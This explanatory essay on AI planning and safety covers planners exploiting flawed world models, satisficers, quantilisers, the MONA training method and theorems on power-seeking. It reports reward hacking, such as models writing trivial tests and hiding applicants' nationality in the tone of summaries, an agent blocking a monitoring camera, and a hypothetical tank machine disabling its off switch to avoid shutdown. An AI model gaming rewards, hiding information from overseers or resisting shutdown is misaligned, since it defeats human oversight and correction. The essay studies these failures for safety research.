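In their main experiment, Tian and colleagues had a planner guide a simulated agent through a door between two rooms to a position shown in a photograph. The planner used a published world model, DINO-WM, and the cross-entropy method, keeping the best 30 of 300 action sequences in each round. The researchers carried out its current plan after every round on each of 148 problems.

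| Rounds of search | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling, but by round 30 the planner's plan failed on 52% of the problems it had solved in some earlier round. In one case the model predicted that the agent would reach its goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

Tian and colleagues traced the fault to the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The world model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, so the search chose actions that were too large. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised the success rate after 30 rounds to 82%. The original model's validation error had been normal, so the usual test hadn't revealed the problem.

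Restricting actions to the range in the training data raised success only to 52%. A better fix used a small network to estimate the total movement between each pair of successive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match. This raised success to 76% without correcting the data. Replanning after acting also helped. With searches of only 10 rounds, the ordinary planner solved 88% of the problems by its second plan, but replanning doesn't help if the first plan does something irreversible.

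The effect isn't universal. Seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8%. *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern, with successes falling from 9 to 8 to 7 out of 16 as the number of updates to a plan rose from 4 to 8 to 12. This is weak support because all the changes in outcome occurred in one scene.

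Whether more search helps depends on why a planner is failing. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the planner's own cost function scored a known solution better than every plan the planner had tried. In a block-pushing task, it did in 17 of 20 failures, so the planner had failed in those cases because its search had not found a good plan. In Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it never did, so some failed plan always scored at least as well as the known solution.

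In Metaworld, the cost function worked well on real results, ranking a success above a failure 94% of the time, but on the model's predictions it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Jia and colleagues also show that, for a fixed set of *N* plans with independent prediction errors of typical size σ, the chosen plan is on average at most 2σ√(2 log *N*) worse than the best available one. This loss stays small even in a long search if the errors are small, but large errors leave plenty of room for the search to choose overrated plans.

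### Turner's case against searching for high ratings

Alex Turner argues more broadly against building any system whose aim is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly, whether the evaluator is a person, a network or a formula inside the machine. Every evaluator has flaws, and a powerful search through a rich set of plans is in effect a search for those flaws.

Turner illustrates this with two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One wants to work hard, while the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work. At first they behave alike. As the second child gets smarter, he notices that irrelevant things affect her ratings, and eventually finds an argument so persuasive that she gives him the highest rating for doing no work. A better evaluator may not help, since a more capable system will also know more about how the evaluator works. Turner expects the same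 problem with goals as simple as petting dogs, so he doesn't think it comes from the complexity of human values.

He objects to a finished system that aims at the rating. That objection doesn't rule out using ratings in training, although a system trained that way might come to seek them.

One objection is that any capable system must evaluate plans somehow, and that a system which searches less will lose to one which searches more. Turner accepts that all evaluation selects for errors to some degree, but he thinks the degree matters. Someone who chooses between three research projects and underrates one because of a bad mood loses little. Turner also argues that searching every possible plan wastes effort, because the system then has to protect its evaluator from its own search.

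The experiments lend some support to Turner's view on competition. In Metaworld, Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 most relevant recorded demonstrations and executed the average without consulting the world model. This solved 127 of 168 tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model was used to choose among the demonstrations. Selecting more hurt performance there because the model was unreliable. In the block-pushing task, where the model's predictions were better, search guided by it outperformed averaging. Another way to limit selection is to use a quantiliser, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary actions.

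Turner's distinction between wanting a result and wanting a high rating is harder to apply to a planner, which works only with predicted states and the numbers it computes from them. Engineers can still choose what the cost function measures. If it measures the sensor reading, a plan to jam the sensor scores very well. If it measures the amount of water in the tank, jamming the sensor doesn't improve the score, provided the world model correctly predicts that jamming adds no water. But the planner may still choose plans whose effect on the water level the world model predicts incorrectly.

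### Optimisers, planners and maximisers

Even a simple optimiser can exploit a bad measure, because best-of-*n* selection needs no world model. If it tries its options in the real world, wrong predictions can't mislead it, but it can still select an option that scores well by jamming the sensor that measures the result. A planner can exploit the measure too, and its predictions can also mislead it. Because it can work out a harmful plan before acting, its first attempt could do the damage.

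An expected-utility maximiser may have an advantage because it can account for its own uncertainty. Suppose the true values of plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One plan scores 4 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 6 with an error variance of 9. A planner that compares raw scores chooses the second. But if the errors are also normal, the expected true values are 4 × 1/2 = 2 and 6 × 1/10 = 0.6, so a maximiser that knows the variances chooses the first. Tian and colleagues tried a rougher version of this idea. Their planner penalised plans for which the predictions of five world models differed, and it solved 61% of the problems instead of 39%.

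This caution works only for errors that the maximiser recognises as possible. If it assumes normal errors and doesn't account for the sensor jamming, it will still rate a score of 100 as excellent, even after halving it. The caution also doesn't help with anything the utility function leaves out, such as the colleague inside the tank.

In any of these systems, small independent errors in the measure make a longer search less useful than it looks, but not harmful. The danger arises when large errors coincide with bad outcomes, and it increases with the number of plans the system can reach. Tests with a weak search may not reveal this danger, because they may never reach the plans with the largest errors.

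## Whether limits on the search remove the danger

If searching hard for the best-scoring plan turns up harmful plans, engineers could make the machine settle for less than the best. They could cap the score a plan can get, accept any plan that is good enough, choose at random among the better plans that people ordinarily use, or let the machine look only a short way ahead. We can test each limit on the tank machine. On average, plan A (running the pump) leaves the tank 10 litres short, plan B (filling it by hand) 2 litres, and plan C (disabling the off switch, then running the pump) 1 litre.

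### A floor on the cost

The tank machine's cost already has a floor, because a tank can't be less than zero litres short. This prevents some kinds of excess. Once the tank is full, more water can't lower the cost, so the machine gains nothing by filling a second tank.

A limit also removes the appeal of long shots. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011), a forum post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, a reader imagines a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The gamble yields 10 paperclips on average, so a machine that maximises the average number prefers it to nine paperclips for certain. If the machine's utility stops rising at nine paperclips, it chooses the certain nine because the gamble is worth almost nothing.

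The floor doesn't rule out plan C, though. Plan A fills the tank in nine runs out of ten, and the floor limits what the machine can gain in those runs. In the tenth, someone switches the pump off, and plan C gains by preventing that.

The same is true of any bounded utility. If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, a plan's expected utility is its probability of success. Raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.09 to expected utility, and raising it from 0.999 to 0.9999 still adds 0.0009. The gains shrink as success becomes more certain, but a maximiser takes any gain that has no offsetting loss.

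Suppose the tank machine's gauge reads 100 litres, but the machine assigns a 1% chance that the gauge is broken and the tank is empty. The expected shortfall is then 1 litre. A check that finds and corrects 99 out of 100 such faults lowers it to 0.01 litres, and a second check lowers it to 0.0001. No number of checks brings it to zero, so the machine always has a reason to check again. Bostrom's paperclip maker could go on counting its 32 paperclips for the same reason. If the checks need electricity, the machine also has a reason to protect its power supply long after the tank is full.

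A small penalty for effort would end the checking. If every action adds a penalty of 0.1, the first check is worthwhile because it saves 0.99, but the second would save only 0.0099. However, the machine still chooses plan C and disables the switch. Plan C takes two actions, so its total rises to 1.2, which is still less than plan B's new total of 2.1.

### Accepting any plan that is good enough

A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set standard. If the standard is an average cost of at most 5, plans B and C both pass. A satisficer that picks between them at random disables the switch half the time. It is safer than a planner that always chooses C, but it is still not safe.

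The result depends on how strict the standard is. With a limit of 10, all three plans pass and the machine picks C a third of the time. With a limit of 1.5, only C passes, so a satisficer with a strict enough standard acts like a maximiser. The result also depends on how many of the acceptable plans interfere with people. If the machine can also hide the pump from its operators, at a cost of 1, then two of the three plans that meet the original standard leave the operators unable to stop it. One of Turner's theorems on power-seeking covers satisficers as well as maximisers.

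A satisficer could take the first acceptable plan it finds instead of choosing at random. The order of the search would then matter, and if it considers common plans first, it will find B before C. As a reader of Armstrong's post pointed out, the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify what it does when several plans are acceptable, and a safe design would need a good rule for choosing among them.

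Armstrong worries about satisficers that can rewrite themselves. His example is a machine that must make an expected nine paperclips, a standard it meets once it is 90% sure it has made ten. A maximiser with the same options always chooses something with at least as much expected utility as the satisficer's choice. So if the satisficer has a strategy that meets its standard, it can also meet the standard by turning itself into a maximiser. This is easier than following the strategy when the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple.

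The word "want" in Armstrong's title is a little strong. A satisficer that already meets its standard gains nothing by becoming a maximiser, and his argument mainly shows that it has no objection to doing so. But a reader described a case in which a satisficer does have a reason to change. Sally, a satisficer whose standard is nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten.

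Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her average would be (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her standard. If she became a maximiser, she would hold out for ten and average (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she can meet her standard only by rewriting herself as one. Another reader objected that she could avoid rewriting herself by choosing her whole strategy in advance, including refusing the nine. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximiser. A third reader replied that it would still be closer to an ordinary satisficer, because it needn't choose the best strategy when several meet the standard.

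One proposed fix would give the agent a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. The agent would then prefer not to become a maximiser that makes paperclips without limit, since that would overshoot the range. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility. The fix removes the reason to overshoot, but it doesn't restrict how the agent stays within the range.

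The tank machine could also rewrite itself, handing the job to a program that minimises the average cost. That program would choose plan C, so handing over the job also has an average cost of 1 and passes. If the satisficer picks at random from B, C and handing over the job, the switch ends up disabled two times out of three. Forbidding the machine to modify itself wouldn't be enough, because it could build a separate maximiser instead.

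*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a later alternative, in which the agent tries to make the average of some quantity equal a target. Suppose the target is an average cost of exactly 5. The tank machine can hit it by choosing plan A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8, or by choosing A with probability 4/9 and C with probability 5/9. The target alone therefore doesn't keep the machine away from the switch, and the designers would need a further rule for choosing between these mixtures.

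### Choosing at random from the better ordinary plans

A quantiliser does have such a rule. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The design starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability before any scoring, for example the probability that a person would take it. The designers also choose a fraction *q*. The quantiliser then works as follows:

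1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. Starting with the best, it keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to *q*. If the last action would take the total above *q*, it keeps only part of that action's probability.
3. It divides the probabilities it has kept by *q*, so that they add up to 1, and draws one action.

Suppose people run the pump 80% of the time, fill the tank by hand (plan B) 19% of the time and disable the switch (plan C) 1% of the time. With *q* = 0.10, the quantiliser keeps all of plan C's 0.01 and 0.09 of plan B's 0.19. Dividing by 0.10 gives plan C a probability of 0.10 and plan B 0.90.

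The quantiliser makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution, because it keeps at most the action's base probability and then divides by *q*. In the example, plan C reaches this limit, going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

| *q* | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 8.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 6.78 |
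| 0.20 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this example, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.20 brings most of the benefit. It saves more than 6 litres on average and raises the chance of disabling the switch to 5%. Lowering *q* again to 0.10 saves only another 0.05 litres and doubles that chance. At 0.01, the quantiliser chooses plan C every time.

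The limit on probabilities also limits expected harm. If the harm *h*(*a*) done by action *a* is never negative, each action contributes at most 1/*q* times as much expected harm as it would under the base distribution, so the total is also at most 1/*q* times as high. With *q* = 0.1, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. If people hide the pump only once in 10,000 times, this quantiliser will do so at most once in 1,000. The designers don't have to know which actions are harmful or include harm in the utility function.

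The condition that harm is never negative is necessary. Suppose the side effects of people's actions are good as often as they are bad, and cancel out on average. Ten times that average is still zero, but a quantiliser whose utility function happens to rank actions with bad side effects highly could do a great deal of damage.

According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on probabilities achieves a higher expected utility. If no action may become more than ten times as likely, the best rule is a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1, which raises the probability of the highest-utility action to its limit, then that of the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

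Quantilisers also give MIRI a reply to the worry that a machine which settles for less than the best outcome will build a maximiser. People rarely hand a job to a maximiser, so a base distribution built on their behaviour gives that action a low probability. A quantiliser can raise that probability by at most a factor of 1/*q*, however well the action scores.

Most of the safety therefore comes from the base distribution. If the designers gave the three tank plans equal probabilities, the best tenth would consist entirely of plan C. The same would happen in a workshop where staff disable the switch 15% of the time because it keeps tripping. The frequency of rare actions is also hard to estimate. Engineers would need thousands of records to tell an action people take one time in 100 from one they take one time in 10,000. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object in *MONA*, a paper about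 a different safeguard, that both the distribution and the right value of *q* are hard to set.

Making a quantiliser more useful can also weaken its limit on harm. MIRI gives the example of a system for curing cancer. If only one in a million plans that people would try leads to a cure, *q* has to be about one in a million for the system to choose such a plan reliably. The guarantee would then allow up to a million times the average harm.

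Repeated use weakens the protection further. Over ten independent jobs, people who disable the switch 1% of the time have about a 10% chance of doing so at least once. For the quantiliser with *q* = 0.1, the chance is 65%. The average harm is still at most ten times as high, provided that one job doesn't affect the next.

When actions build on each other, the factor multiplies. Suppose disabling the switch takes three steps, and at each step people go ahead once in 100 times. They complete all three once in a million times. If a quantiliser chooses each step separately, and going ahead is always the best-scoring option, it goes ahead at each step once in 10 times. It completes all three once in 1,000 times, so the sequence is 1,000 times as likely as it is with people. In general, *n* separate choices can make a sequence up to (1/*q*)ⁿ times as likely.

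Applying the rule once, to whole sequences of actions, brings the factor back down to 1/*q*. But the machine then performs like the best tenth of people's complete attempts. On a long job, that may be far worse than choosing from the best tenth of actions at every step. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and calls for further research into whether a variant can solve this.

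### Looking only a short way ahead

A short planning horizon, by contrast, removes the reward for preparation. Suppose the pump takes ten minutes to fill the tank and the machine plans only ten minutes ahead. The only person who might use the off switch comes by once an hour and is next due in 40 minutes. Nobody can interrupt the pump within those ten minutes, so plan A has an average cost of 0 and plan C a cost of 1, and the machine leaves the switch alone.

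If the visit is five minutes away, the machine has the same reason as before to choose plan C. A short horizon therefore protects only against interference with events beyond it, and on a longer job the visit will eventually fall within it. Long tasks also require someone else to plan ahead, as people did for V-JEPA 2's robot arm by providing photographs of intermediate goals.

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, apply a similar idea to training. Their method is called MONA, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, using an early action to make a later one pay. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such preparation. For the first of *n* actions, it adjusts the agent to increase

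*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ,

the reward for that action plus all the later rewards. MONA increases only *r*₁ + *v*₁, where *v*₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the action led to. An action that sets up a later trick therefore earns nothing extra unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for variety. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write useless tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower in training, but its code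 did better on tests it hadn't written.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

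The model trained in the ordinary way scored above this limit by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the score stayed at about 0.4, and changing only the nationality in an application did not affect the results.

In the experiment closest to the tank, an agent on a small grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from data released with the original paper. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also applied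 MONA to an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent stopped blocking it.

In tests of horizons between these two extremes, longer ones made the agent more likely to block the camera. But when the overseer's judgements were very noisy, an agent with a short horizon often failed to do the task, and needed a somewhat longer horizon to succeed.

The method depends on keeping outcomes out of the overseer's judgement. In a variant of the loan experiment, the overseer based its approval of each summary on the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading it. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because doing so now raised its approval. *MONA three month later*, an update from the researchers, warns against using a prediction market or an accurate simulator for the same reason. Either could predict that a trick will produce a good-looking result without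 revealing that it is a trick.

MONA doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. If disabling the tank's switch were one action with an immediate reward, a short horizon wouldn't discourage it, so the designers would have to rely on the overseer's disapproval. MONA stops this stage of training from rewarding long-term plans, but the trained model could still make them.

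The main loss with MONA is strategies that people don't understand. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move little approval. MONA can still improve on its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each action, perfect optimisation with MONA gets at least as much reward as the expert. But ordinary training will usually get more reward. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because, as one of them explained in the discussion of *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, serious reward hacking was still uncommon.

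The overseer in the camera experiment had nearly ideal foresight, which real overseers lack. Heath replaced this overseer with small classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Its training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that fails most of the time has few chances to cheat, so this isn't yet evidence that MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer.

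### Language models told to hold a target

Engineers build all these limits into a machine's choices or its training. With a language model, a user can instead describe the limit in words, but the model may not keep to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, kept to such limits. In each test, each model did ten runs of 100 steps and had access to the full history of its actions and rewards.

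In the simplest test, two models each had to keep a level close to a target. At every step the level changed at random by between −5 and +3, and the model chose how much to add. It earned 1 point for each unit it added, but if the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit between them. Both models mostly succeeded.

When the models had to maintain two independent levels, both sometimes pushed one of them up without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for a few steps and then began adding too much to the second level. From the 31st step it mostly raised the amount by five each time, adding 15, then 20, then 25. By the 99th step it was adding 325, and the level was 10,984 above its target. It earned 325 points for that addition and lost about 110,000 for overshooting the target.

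These losses are evidence that the model was not maximising its rewards. The rewards were correct and visible to the model, so an agent that maximised them would have stopped adding. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations, including that the model copies the pattern of its own recent actions, or that it falls back on maximising when it is uncertain. The regular steps of five fit the first explanation well. A line of ordinary code that blocked any addition while the level was above its target would have prevented the runaway increase.

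In another test, the models divided up to 10 units between two totals at each step. Rewards shrank as each total grew, and there was a penalty for imbalance. Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, but from the 11th step it put all 10 into the first total, which reached 1,076 by the end of the run while the other stayed at 154. Telling the models outright that balance was beneficial improved the results, but some runs still failed in this way.

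How often models fail this way is unclear, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected runs and no overall failure rate. Their plan for further research, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, says it happens "occasionally". Both models they tested are far weaker than the best current ones, so the experiments are better evidence that this kind of failure exists than that it is common today.

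*SimulCost* (2026) found a milder failure to stop in a more practical setting. Language models had to choose settings for physics simulations and were told that every attempt added to the cost. The models had trouble judging when a result was good enough. Experts who read their reasoning found cases in which a model reached an acceptable result early but kept searching for the best one, and others in which a model stopped at the first result that passed the main test and missed a cheaper solution.

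## Which choosing rules lead to seeking power

In the tank example, a satisficer could disable the off switch half the time, and so could some quantilisers, although neither always takes the best plan. Alex Turner and other researchers have proved theorems that help explain this. The theorems concern how many of a machine's possible goals would lead it to stay on and keep its options open, and how that number depends on the way it chooses.

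### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model called a Markov decision process. It has states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so a reward *t* steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

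Turner and colleagues treat each reward function as a possible goal, and define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let *V*(*s*) be the highest expected total that an agent can collect from state *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) the reward for *s* itself. The power of *s* is the average, over some distribution of reward functions, of

((1 − γ)/γ) × (*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)).

Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward from the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

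Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A machine that is off for good stays in one state and gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. A machine that is on, and can move to any of three end states and stay there, picks the one with the highest reward. The highest of three such numbers averages 3/4, so the machine has more power when it is on.

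This comparison depends on the distribution. If the only possible goal were to be off, the off state would have the most power. To get a more general result, Turner and colleagues permute the rewards, keeping the same numbers but assigning them to different states. If a reward function gives 5 to being off and 2 to a full tank, one of its permutations swaps the two numbers. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, whichever function we start from, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second.

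The proof pairs permutations of the rewards. Suppose the states that a machine can reach by staying on include a relabelled copy of every state it can reach by shutting down. Whenever a permutation makes shutting down better, swapping the rewards of the shutdown states with those of their copies gives another permutation that makes staying on better. Different permutations have different partners, so staying on is better under at least as many permutations as shutting down is.

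In environments with this kind of symmetry, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The result about shutdown covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend not to end up in any one inescapable state if they could reach several others, and the model treats being off as one such state. In Pac-Man, where touching a ghost ends the game, most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

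Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every permutation equal weight, while designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their theorems also apply only to optimal policies, and few trained systems are optimal.

### Four end states

A small example shows how much depends on optimality. Suppose an operator asks the tank machine to shut down. The machine can accept and end up off, or it can stay on and choose whether the tank ends up full, half-full or empty. The machine's goal is a ranking of these four end states from best to worst. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings, which we will treat as equally likely for now.

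Being off comes first in 6 of the 24 rankings, so a machine that always takes its favourite option stays on in the other 18, which is 3/4 of all the rankings. The table gives the probability of staying on for this machine and for machines that choose differently.

| Choosing rule | Off ranked 1st | Off ranked 2nd | Off ranked 3rd | Off ranked 4th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
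| Picks at random from the top two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Takes the worst | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Picks at random from all four | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Accepts shutdown whatever the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The machine that picks from its top two options is a satisficer, and on average it stays on exactly as often as the maximiser. But when being off ranks highest, the maximiser always shuts down, while the satisficer stays on half the time.

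The averages are the same because each end state occupies each place in the ranking equally often. Whichever place a rule picks from, the end state there is "off" a quarter of the time. The last rule is the only exception, because it picks a particular end state regardless of where it ranks.

### Retargetable rules

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, call the relevant property retargetability. A choosing rule is retargetable from shutdown to staying on if, for every goal that makes shutdown more likely than staying on, some permutation of that goal makes staying on more likely. If *n* permutations do this and always produce different goals, then at least *n* times as many goals make staying on more likely as make shutdown more likely.

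For the maximiser in the example, *n* is 3. In each of the 6 rankings that put being off first, we can swap being off with each of the other three end states in turn. This produces 18 different rankings, and the machine stays on in all of them.

The theorem doesn't require an agent to choose well. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it covers agents that take the best of several random options, agents that choose at random but give better options a higher probability, satisficers, and even agents that choose the worst option. Armstrong feared that a satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser, but the theorem applies to satisficers even if they never do this.

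The theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided the options for staying on include enough relabelled copies of those for shutting down. Some retargetable rules don't use utilities at all. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a number from 1 to 6 controls Pac-Man, who runs into the ghost if the number is 1. Changing it to any of the other five numbers saves him.

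A machine that picks at random from all four end states also meets the definition, but only trivially, since no goal makes it more likely to shut down. A machine that picks each action at random wouldn't necessarily resist its operators. As Turner and Tadepalli point out, turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Staying on against an operator's wishes may take many coordinated steps, and a machine choosing each step at random would rarely complete them.

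The theorem applies to quantilisers if their base distribution gives every option the same probability. With *q* = 1/2, such a quantiliser picks at random from the top two options, as the satisficer in the table does. But suppose the base distribution comes from people who accept shutdown 97% of the time and choose each of the other end states 1% of the time. With *q* = 0.1, the quantiliser stays on with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on whether being off ranks first, second, third or last. The average is 0.15, and no ranking makes it more likely to stay on than to shut down. It isn't retargetable in the relevant sense because the base distribution stays the same when the goal changes.

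### Which planners meet the condition

A planner that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost follows its goal, because changing its cost function changes the plan it picks. For such a change to retarget it from shutting down to staying on, the planner must also be able to find plans that keep it on. Turner and Tadepalli expect powerful planners to be retargetable in this way if they can reliably find high-scoring outcomes.

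Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the role of skill with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. In their example, the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and there is a sword further on. A capable agent that stays in the first room must value the key more than the sword, so swapping the two values makes it leave the room. DQN, an early program that learned to play Atari games, isn't good enough at exploring to leave the first room, so no such swap can make it leave. In 2022, when AI agents were much weaker, Turner and Tadepalli thought that the learning systems of the time were harmless for a similar reason, and that this protection would disappear as the systems improved.

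Whether a machine tends to seek power also depends on what its goal ranks. At the start of the game, the player has five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. A machine that ranks only its immediate actions will prefer one of the other four in 4/5 of the possible rankings, and die. A machine that ranks the situations it could be in much later will usually climb down, because far more of those situations require it to be alive. A planner with a very short horizon is closer to the first machine, so it may have no tendency to protect itself even if its next action is fully retargetable.

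The V-JEPA 2 robot planner is retargetable among arm positions, since it moves the arm to a different place when given a different photograph. However, its predictions and options do not involve an off switch, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to avoid shutdown.

LeCun's proposed architecture combines a changeable task with fixed guardrails. Suppose a guardrail penalises evading shutdown by more than any task could reward it. The machine would then accept shutdown whatever its task, as under the last rule in the table, but could still do many kinds of work. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are more retargetable, because being useful means being able to complete a range of tasks. This is plausible for tasks, but a machine that can be retargeted from filling tanks to cleaning rooms can't necessarily be retargeted from accepting shutdown to staying on.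 It is difficult, as plan D showed, to build a guardrail that detects every way of evading control.

### Goals that fit the training

Developers train a system until it behaves well on the training tasks. This rules out many goals, so the system's goals aren't a random draw from all possible ones. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take this into account. They assume that a trained agent learns a reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used, and they consider every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

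Many goals can pass this test. In the game CoinRun, an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end explained the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can't return to any state it visited in training. It can shut down, or it can go to one of *n* states that it can visit again and again. Its training doesn't determine the rewards for these states, so permuting those rewards produces goals that fit the training equally well. The theorem implies that at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three such states the figure is 3/4, as in the tank example, and with 99 it is 99%.

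The proof again swaps rewards. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 once for shutting down, and a reward of 1 each time it visits another state, with repeated visits worth a total of 4 after discounting. The agent shuts down, because 10 is more than 4. After a swap, shutting down is worth 1 and repeated visits to the other state are worth 40, so the agent stays on. The theorem needs a discount rate high enough for repeated visits to be worth more than a single one, and it doesn't allow negative rewards.

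This is closer to real training than a count of all possible goals, but it still assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits. In effect, nothing the agent learned about familiar states affects what it values in new ones. Trained networks carry lessons over to new situations, though not always the right ones, as CoinRun shows. The theorem also assumes that the agent never experienced shutdown in training, so it does not apply if developers include shutdown in the training tasks. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and hope that others will relax them.

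Training might also favour power-seeking goals over others. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with undesirable goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goals behind it. If this is right, treating all goals as equally likely could understate the danger. The argument applies only to a system that already has such goals and understands its training, and the paper's argument includes no estimate of how often training would produce one.

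### What random desires imply

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out which choices those desires would make rational. He finds only three biases. The agent tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its present desires, and that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, new technology or self-improvement.

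These biases can be small. Suppose an agent can choose either of two outcomes for certain, or an even gamble between two others. If the four outcomes' values are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the gamble is less likely to be the best option because it averages two values. But it is still the best about 30% of the time, compared with a third if there were no bias.

Gallow's findings are consistent with the tank example. If the machine had to choose between being off and one fixed alternative, such as a full tank, each would place above the other in 12 of the 24 rankings. Staying on has an advantage only because it leaves the machine three end states to choose from. Survival often gives an agent more choices, but whether it does depends on the decision.

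Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take a long time and he might fail. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources.

The tank example leaves out the risk that an attempt to stay on fails. Suppose each end state has a random value between 0 and 1, and an attempt to stay on fails with probability *p*, leaving the machine with a value of 0. The best of the three end states it can reach by staying on is worth 3/4 on average, so the attempt is worth making for a share (1 − *p*) × 3/4 of the possible goals. A one-in-three risk of failure lowers this share from 3/4 to 1/2.

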